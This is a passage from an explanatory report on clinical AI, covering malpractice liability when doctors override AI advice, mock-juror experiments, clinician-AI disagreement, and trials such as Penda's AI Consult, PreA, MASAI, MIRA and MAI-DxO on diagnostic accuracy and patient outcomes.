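The automated search for omissions is the most developed of these. Grolleau and colleagues used the votes of ten language models to judge whether a summary contained each important fact, and compared the results with the majority view of seven physicians. Agreement with that view, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was 0.81 for the models and averaged 0.67 for a single physician. This would let a hospital check many more summaries than its experts could read. But physicians had picked the important facts from discharge summaries that colleagues had already written. On a ward, somebody would have to identify those facts before a finished summary existed, or the models would have to choose them and might miss the same things as the agent.

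If AI did cause the fall in detection in Poland, working without AI every few days wasn't enough to prevent the decline. Pilots instead train with an instructor who introduces failures and tells them how they did. A hospital could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning doctors to ordinary work without AI or to short sessions with planted errors and feedback, then measuring how many real errors each group caught six months later.

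Limiting the number of drafts costs the most, so a clinic may put it off. If ten doctors each review 30 drafts a day and spend three minutes on each, they need 15 hours in total, about the working day of two full-time clinicians. A clinic that can't pay for those hours could give the agent less to do, or stop requiring signatures on the least risky drafts and have auditors check a sample carefully.

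## Who is responsible when the clinician and the AI disagree?

A doctor who has time to check an AI's advice may still hesitate to reject it if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Toro-Tobon and colleagues open their BMJ article with an endocrinologist who sees a nodule on a patient's thyroid ultrasound that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The doctor can order a needle biopsy to test the nodule's cells or rely on her own reading.

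| | The nodule is cancer (AI right) | The nodule is a cyst (AI wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor follows the AI** | The biopsy finds the cancer, and the patient has little reason to sue | The patient has a needless biopsy and could complain, but the doctor can point to the AI's warning |
| **Doctor overrides the AI** | The diagnosis comes late, and the patient can use the AI's warning against the doctor | The patient avoids a biopsy, but the doctor has had to document and justify the decision |

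The late diagnosis is the worst outcome for both of them. Some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer could find the warning years later. A needless biopsy also does harm, but a patient who learns that the nodule is benign is more likely to feel relieved than to contact a lawyer.

### How mock jurors judge an override

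In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported for Axios that mock jurors are harder on radiologists who disagree with an AI's warning. The finding comes from a study that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows results for the brain bleed.

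| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

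The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects how many people side with the patient. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without AI, 74 of 140 (53%) did. That is close to the 56% in the earlier study's version without AI, so an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

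This is a legal argument for cognitive forcing, since the radiologist commits to a judgement before seeing the AI's. But a second reading takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

Two experiments on cancer treatment compared how people judge doctors who follow bad advice and doctors who reject good advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 US adults and analysed answers from 1,356. Each participant read about an AI that recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual one. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial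 Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
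| Accepted advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give an unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

In 2020, the two highest ratings went to doctors who had followed advice that turned out to be wrong. Even a doctor who rejected advice to give an unusual dose, and so gave standard care, scored lower than one who accepted it. In 2023 that difference was no longer significant, and the penalty for rejecting standard advice had fallen from 1.9 points to 0.7. The two US samples came from different recruitment firms, so these results aren't firm evidence that attitudes changed. Rejecting standard advice also meant departing from standard practice, which probably explains part of the penalty.

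The thyroid case could be classified either way. The endocrinologist would say that standard care is to leave a simple cyst alone, while the patient's lawyer would say it is to biopsy a suspicious nodule.

None of these participants heard opposing experts or deliberated with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims settle before trial. Jurors' attitudes still matter because lawyers settle with a likely verdict in mind. But every case in the experiments involved a patient who had been harmed, so they can't show how often an override leads to a lawsuit. They also didn't measure whether the risk of a lawsuit changes doctors' decisions.

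### When refusing is riskier than agreeing

Even when a hospital gives every doctor the authority to reject an AI's advice, doctors have little practical freedom to do so if rejecting it is legally riskier than agreeing. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because an error will count against them.

Suppose an AI recommends biopsies for 100 thyroid nodules that an endocrinologist would leave alone, and five turn out to be cancer. If she overrides the AI every time, 95 patients avoid a needless biopsy and five get a late diagnosis. If she follows it every time, she has no late diagnoses to defend, but 95 patients have a biopsy they didn't need. Doctors and patients can reasonably disagree about which is better. Whichever it is, fear of a lawsuit pushes her towards the biopsies, and the patients bear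 most of the burden.

An AI's all-clear could have the opposite effect, making a doctor feel safer dismissing a slight doubt about a scan. Mock jurors were no harder on a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had also missed, and they were much more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate.

Fear of legal liability could also distort the audits that some hospitals want to use instead of prior approval. If doctors accept advice they doubt to protect themselves, the agent's override rate falls and it looks more reliable than it is.

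### What the law settles and what it leaves open

Courts have few precedents on AI and malpractice, so they mostly have to apply the ordinary rules. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that in both the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Courts increasingly judge a breach by what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, and less by custom alone.

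That standard can change as AI spreads. *Beyond Automation* proposes the term "professional exigibility" for what can reasonably be demanded of professionals, which may come to include considering a validated and widely available AI tool. A doctor might then have to defend a decision not to consult it.

Developers' liability is less settled. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

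In England and Wales, patients may find it hard to use product liability law, which wouldn't require them to prove that the maker was careless. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, explains that courts there have held that software isn't a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, although the position isn't entirely settled. Patients can still sue for negligence. Medical Protection, which defends doctors, fears that doctors will become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim even when they had little control over the AI.

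US state medical boards, which license and discipline physicians, put the responsibility on the physician. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted a policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, points out that the policy holds physicians responsible even though it acknowledges that they may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. The policy is guidance for the boards and doesn't determine who pays damages.

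The FSMB has begun to revisit the subject and convened a workgroup in early October 2026 to develop recommendations for boards that oversee the use of clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). KFF also reports that a new California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use such tools. That requirement doesn't necessarily protect clinicians whose judgement proves wrong.

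Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because hospitals can't easily find faults in software they can't inspect. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### What a disagreement is about

Even if the rule on liability were clear, the endocrinologist would still have to decide whether to order the biopsy. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that she should first work out why she and the AI disagree.

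In an invented case, a 75-year-old patient is short of breath and has a small blood clot in the lung. The patient has bled from the gut before and is worried about blood thinners. An AI called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of a blood thinner. Dr Parker would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely. Medical guidelines don't settle the question.

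Pozzi and colleagues consider three common rules and find each too simple:

- **Defer to the AI.** PE-TER can compare the patient with many similar ones, but it may lack what Parker learned by examining and listening to this one.
- **Overrule the AI.** Laws and guidelines say that a person must be able to do this, but not when it is right to do so. Parker could throw away a useful warning.
- **Ask a second doctor.** This takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the second doctor might suggest a third treatment.

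Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence or weigh the same evidence differently. They may also be guarding against different dangers, since PE-TER's advice protects against another clot and Parker's against a bleed. Once Parker knows why they disagree, she can reconsider her view, gather more evidence, repeat a test or change the treatment. In this case, she might choose a shorter course of the blood thinner. She should also tell the patient about the clot, even if she decides not to treat it.

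Pozzi and colleagues want doctors to stay alert even when the AI agrees with them, because both can be wrong. They oppose a single standard protocol for all disagreements.

The endocrinologist and the AI disagree mostly about evidence. She could look again at the part of the image the AI flagged, repeat the scan or show it to a colleague, because there is usually time for a second opinion on a thyroid nodule. Her question has a factual answer, so if the AI proved more accurate than endocrinologists on nodules like this one, she would have good reason to defer to it about the risk of cancer. But the patient would still have to decide whether that risk justified a biopsy.

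This approach is sensible for one difficult case, but a doctor with 30 drafts to check can't investigate every difference. It also offers limited legal protection. If Parker's patient had a major bleed on the shorter course, a lawyer could argue that neither the AI nor Parker's first judgement had supported it.

### Three ways to change the incentives

Without any new law, a hospital could start by asking doctors to record why they rejected the AI's advice. According to Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, insurers already expect notes that explain why a doctor agreed or disagreed with an AI tool. The endocrinologist might write, "AI: suspicious. My reading: fluid-filled cyst, no solid part. Patient agrees to a repeat scan in six months." The note would show a court that she had considered the warning.

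The hospital would need to ask for the same short note when the doctor agrees with the AI, at least for serious decisions, or agreeing would still be easier. Bernstein's team could test whether notes help in court by adding one to the brain bleed case. If a good note cut the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient from 73% to 58%, about 155 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably.

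On 9 November 2026, the AMA adopted a policy to seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Legislators would still have to pass these laws. They would remove much of the legal pressure to agree with the AI, but blanket protection would also cover a doctor who dismissed a correct AI warning without looking at the scan. The patient might then have nobody to sue, because the AI's maker had done nothing wrong.

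A narrower law could protect only reasoned overrides, where the doctor examined the evidence and recorded at the time a reason that a competent colleague could accept. This would encourage doctors to think before overriding the AI. The AMA also wants to protect physicians when a tool they used as intended harms a patient. If the law broadly protected doctors whether they followed or rejected the AI, it would give them little reason to check its advice.

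The third remedy is to hold each party liable for what it controls, in line with the AMA's principle that accountability should depend on authority, knowledge and the ability to prevent harm. In the thyroid case, the doctor would be liable for how carefully she read the scan. The developer would be liable for defects in the tool and for hiding its error rate, and the hospital for requiring doctors to use it or leaving them no time to disagree. The AMA's November policy would make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require a particular AI product. It would also make AI companies carry liability insurance and disclose performance data. A doctor's lawyer could show that data to jurors.

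Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would let states license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI without a doctor. The bill would recognise a provider–patient relationship between the company and a patient who relies on the service, so the company would presumably owe the patient a duty of care, as a doctor does. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. Under the current version, a company would automatically get a provisional licence on its own sworn statement if the state didn't decide within 90 days. Patients might therefore have to rely on lawsuits to make up for weak checks before licensing.

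If each party is liable for what it controls, doctors still have a reason to be careful about what they can influence. This would be harder to apply than holding whoever signed liable, because a court would have to work out who controlled what. In response, developers might also make their tools flag more harmless nodules, since a missed cancer would cost them more than a false alarm. But a hospital that had to pay for errors caused by rushed reviews would have a financial reason to give doctors more time.

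## Do patients do better when clinicians and AI work together?

Most research on clinical AI measures whether clinicians notice errors or write better plans, rather than whether patients end up healthier. A few large randomised trials have followed real patients whose care was shared between clinicians and AI, and their results are more modest than those from simulations.

### Better notes, but no clear change in health

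The most direct test was at Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network whose AI Consult tool shows clinicians a green, yellow or red signal as they write up a visit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group the clinician was in.

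The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or was harmed, for instance by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Two physicians judged each reported event, also without knowing which group the patient was in.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
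| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients (0.3%) | 17 patients (0.4%) |
| Antibiotics given or withheld correctly in patients with a fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77), but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08). The 23% estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Given these results, a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

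The written record did improve. A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing who had used AI Consult. For the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool. However, the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. Abaluck and colleagues found a similar gap between how reviewers rated AI-assisted plans and what physicians on site saw.

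The tool cost about four US cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the analysis.

### How the adjusted result can favour AI when the raw rates don't

Patients of clinicians with the tool had slightly more treatment failures, but the adjusted estimate leans towards fewer. This is probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and clinicians aren't spread evenly over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 of the patients analysed saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

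In an invented example with two clinics, Clinic A treats sicker patients, and most of its visits happen to fall in the AI group.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 60 of 2,500 (2.4%) | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Failures at both clinics | 72 of 4,000 (1.80%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate by a fifth at each clinic, but it looks slightly harmful in the combined totals because the AI group has more of the sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A model that adjusts for each clinic's usual failure rate shows the benefit. The trial's model adjusted for both clinics and individual clinicians, and its estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, though none of these clinics had enough patients for a conclusive result on its own.

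The adjustment is reasonable, but there were only 196 failures among 103 clinicians, an average of fewer than two each, so the estimate depends a good deal on the model's assumptions. A future trial could avoid most of this problem by randomising separately within each clinic, so that every clinic had similar numbers in both groups.

### Good warnings that clinicians only half followed

Patients can benefit from a warning only if somebody acts on it. The panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts, which are reserved for serious concerns, and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel judged 71.6% of their responses unjustified.

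Agweyu and colleagues also report how the panel judged each kind of response.

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Didn't follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Outright refusals make up less than a third of the unjustified responses. Far more often, the clinician followed only part of the alert's recommendations. For example, a doctor warned about a feverish child's drug dose and missing malaria test might correct the dose but skip the test. The panel may have judged some cases too harshly because it worked from the records. A clinician may have known that the drug was out of stock or that the family couldn't pay for the test, without recording it.

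In the experiments with planted errors, clinicians had the opposite problem and followed wrong advice. The design of the tools may explain much of the difference. AI Consult gives advice after the clinician has recorded a decision, so following it means changing the plan and perhaps ordering something more. In most of the experiments, the advice arrived before the clinician had decided on an answer, and accepting it took no extra work. If people tend to choose the option that takes less effort, the same doctor could sign an agent's faulty draft and dismiss its correct warning. No trial has tested this directly, but the possibility is a good reason for hospitals to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, particularly for agents that write drafts and also raise alerts.

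Only 42 of the 1,000 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, too few to show how well Penda's clinicians resist bad advice. The alerts do suggest that there is more room to improve how clinicians respond to them than to improve the alerts themselves. The tool used GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, but a better model could have improved fewer than one in ten of these alerts. It might also have caught problems that GPT-4o missed. In Penda's 2025 study, unresolved red warnings became less common while clinicians received coaching and follow-up. The trial added no incentives or enforcement, so it tested the tool as clinicians would ordinarily use it.

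NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which the advice mattered. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist then diagnosed a congenital heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and says they are seldom wrong. A child like this could benefit greatly without noticeably changing the average outcome for thousands of patients, most of whom have infections that clear up anyway.

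### A chatbot that interviews the patient first

AI can also do its work before the clinician starts. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two busy hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. PreA asked patients about their symptoms and history for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

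The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the PreA chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone, 28.7% shorter than the 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. Patients who had used PreA also rated ease of communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44. Help from staff made no significant difference, so most patients could apparently manage the chatbot by themselves.

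Some of the other results are weaker than they look. The 111 specialists rated PreA's reports more than twice as helpful as the usual ones, which gave only the patient's age and sex. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings. The study did not measure whether patients recovered faster or received the right diagnosis more often. Shorter visits reduce the wait for other patients, but they could harm a patient whose doctor stops asking questions too soon.

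Tao and colleagues did check whether the chatbot was steering the specialists. They trained a program to tell 576 clinical notes from visits with PreA apart from 300 notes from visits without it. If doctors had been adopting the AI's text or conclusions wholesale, the program should have been able to distinguish the two. It scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA picks that were correct. Tossing a coin for each note would score about the same with this mix. The researchers also found no significant difference in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments.

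The PreA paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors weren't directly adopting the AI's content. It is good evidence against copying, though copying was already difficult because doctors read the report on the patient's phone and couldn't paste from it. It is much weaker evidence about whether PreA influenced their judgement, because a doctor who accepted its diagnosis and wrote it down in the usual five words would produce an ordinary note. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features, so many of them evidently paid attention to those diagnoses. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report.

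A stronger test would be to plant a few wrong diagnoses in reports for simulated patients and count how many reached the doctor's note. Using the phone is still a simple idea worth copying, since a doctor who writes the note herself must at least decide what to put in it.

### Letting AI decide which scans get a second reader

The best results so far come from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial in which AI directed the radiologists' attention. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. The trial compared this with a system in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

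Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI reduced the reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%. For 1,000 women, that would mean about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000, because roughly 120 women would get a second reader instead of all 1,000.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily benefit women, because some cancers would never have made them ill. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancer, which is diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round and is often aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the results for almost 106,000 women.

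| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had set out to show that the new system was not meaningfully worse, which they had defined beforehand as ruling out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The plausible range went from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the system narrowly met that standard. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

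These figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, while only 11 fewer appeared in the two years after screening. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have needed treatment. Longer follow-up could show how many cancers were of each kind.

The MASAI trial took place under favourable conditions. Screening produces the same kind of image for every woman, the question is always whether she has cancer, and the Swedish programme already had two readers, so it could remove one without leaving a scan unread. A clinic with one doctor has no second reader to remove. The closest equivalent there would be to let software choose which of an agent's drafts the doctor must read slowly, and that would need its own trial. MASAI also can't show how much of the benefit came from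 sorting the scans and how much from marking suspicious areas.

### Would the AI do better alone?

A clinician made the final decision in all these trials, so they can't show whether the AI would have done better or worse alone. A 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues raised the possibility that it would have done better. They gave 50 US physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by those who used conventional references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-reference group. That model is now obsolete, but the experiment showed that access to a model that outperforms doctors doesn't automatically improve their diagnoses.

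The same year, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

To see why, suppose an AI diagnoses 88 of 100 patients correctly, a doctor diagnoses 78 correctly, and both are right for 72. Then both are wrong for six. Of the remaining 22, the AI alone is right for 16 and the doctor alone for six.

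| How the doctor settles the 22 disagreements | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 78 |
| Keeps her own answer half the time, at random | 83 |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 88 |
| Keeps five of her six right answers, and gives up 14 of her 16 wrong ones | 91 |
| Recognises every error | 94 |

A doctor working with an AI does better than the AI alone only if she can tell when to overrule it. Even when the team does no better overall, her involvement can be worthwhile if the errors she catches are the dangerous ones. Emanuel and his co-authors predict that human involvement will make superior AI worse, but this depends on doctors being poor at judging when to overrule it.

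Recent studies mostly compare AI alone with doctors alone. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built an agent called MIRA that works through a simulated emergency visit inside a test version of a health record. It questions the patient, orders and reads tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, requests operations and arranges admission. Another AI plays the patient, answering from the history in a real patient's record. Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of the same cases.

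| | MIRA | Four board-certified physicians | Six physicians of mixed seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Asked for a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Ordered the blood tests in the original record | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Ordered the imaging in the original record | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA also kept closer to treatment guidelines. A physician checked its 468 prescriptions for 56 patients and found no dangerous drug interactions or allergy conflicts, but 15 prescriptions gave the wrong route of administration. In a separate test on 80 cases of pneumonia or a clot in the lung, MIRA admitted every patient who needed admission, along with nine of the 42 who could have gone home.

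The comparison probably favoured the software. Everyone had to choose blood tests one by one from a list of 246, whereas doctors normally order them in ready-made panels, and this may partly explain why the physicians ordered fewer. Every case had one of eight diagnoses, and the researchers removed cases that lacked essential information. The training data for MIRA's model may also have included some of the records, though Ferber and colleagues think this unlikely because researchers must register to access them. They recommend that physicians continue to approve such an agent's advice until trials with real patients have tested it.

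Microsoft's MAI-DxO system did even better against doctors in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. The system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests while several simulated specialists debate the diagnosis. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), it solved 83% of 304 complex published cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference materials. On more ordinary emergency department cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%. It also chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

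The doctors were generalists, who would normally refer a patient with a very rare disease to a specialist, so the 36% doesn't measure how often such patients go undiagnosed in practice. The gap on emergency cases is harder to discount.

Google's AMIE also matched or outperformed 21 primary care physicians in 100 multi-visit scenarios, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a clot in the lung who got worse after treatment. The medical team suspected that the drug wasn't working, but the AI correctly suggested heart inflammation linked to the patient's lupus.

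There is now strong evidence that AI alone can diagnose written cases better than doctors. But neither the MIRA study nor Microsoft's gave doctors its AI system to work with, so they can't show whether a doctor working with a current AI would do better than the AI alone.

### Why simulated accuracy doesn't settle patient outcomes

A simulation has to fill gaps in the original record, so when MAI-DxO asked for something that wasn't in the file, the simulation could make up a plausible answer. The recorded diagnoses used to judge answers may also be wrong. Libnanews reports that clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. Real patients may also forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or mention the important fact only as they are leaving.

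A correct diagnosis improves a patient's health only if the clinician acts on it, the patient takes the treatment and the treatment works. Suppose, in an invented example, that an AI corrects the diagnosis of 100 patients in every 1,000. Clinicians fully act on the correction for 20 of them, about the rate for Penda's red alerts, and 16 of those 20 take the new treatment as prescribed. If one in five of the 16 would have got worse without the treatment, and it always works, about three patients in 1,000 benefit. If clinicians fully acted on 80 of the 100 corrections, about 13 would benefit. Getting clinicians to act on correct advice more often could therefore help more patients than raising diagnostic accuracy by a few percentage points.

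In primary care, many patients recover whatever the clinician does, and even meaningful improvements in reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure easily. Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, makes both points in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Adding more cases to the diagnosis studies in *Science* and *Nature* wouldn't solve this problem. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, also concludes that the existing comparisons don't establish that AI is safe or effective in real care.

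Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients, rather than simulated ones, will talk directly to its system, and independent physicians will assess the same patients. To learn whether patients do better, the researchers would also have to let the system's advice affect some patients' care and follow what happened to them.

### How large a trial would have to be

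The Kenyan researchers planned for about 9,000 patients because they hoped to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. On the same assumptions, detecting a smaller fall, from 2% to 1.5%, would take roughly 40,000 patients. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer than treatment failures, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in those would take more than 100,000. Bilal Mateen, who led the work at the global health organisation PATH, told NPR that about 139,000 people would be needed.

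Choosing patients who are more likely to get worse can make a trial affordable, because it would need fewer of them. If 10% of people leaving hospital with heart failure had a serious setback within a month, about 8,000 patients would be enough to detect a reduction to 7.5%. The result would apply only to such patients, but an agent's mistakes would also matter most for them.

The trial should compare at least three arrangements: clinicians without AI, clinicians who receive the AI's warnings about their own plans, and clinicians who approve an agent's drafts. Researchers could randomise whole wards within each hospital, so that one hospital with sicker patients couldn't distort the result. They would need to record what the AI advised, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. Without those records, they couldn't tell whether a disappointing result meant that the advice was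 poor, that clinicians ignored it or that it made no difference to the illness.

Researchers could ethically test an agent that acts without prior approval only on tasks where smaller studies had found this safe. Like MASAI, such a trial would test whether patients do no worse. If 2% of patients had a setback under ordinary approval, researchers would need about 38,000 patients to rule out an increase to 2.4%, and more if they randomised wards. A health system that renews hundreds of thousands of prescriptions a year could enrol that many within months, but it would have to follow them long enough to detect the strokes, bleeds and missed diagnoses that a renewal can cause.
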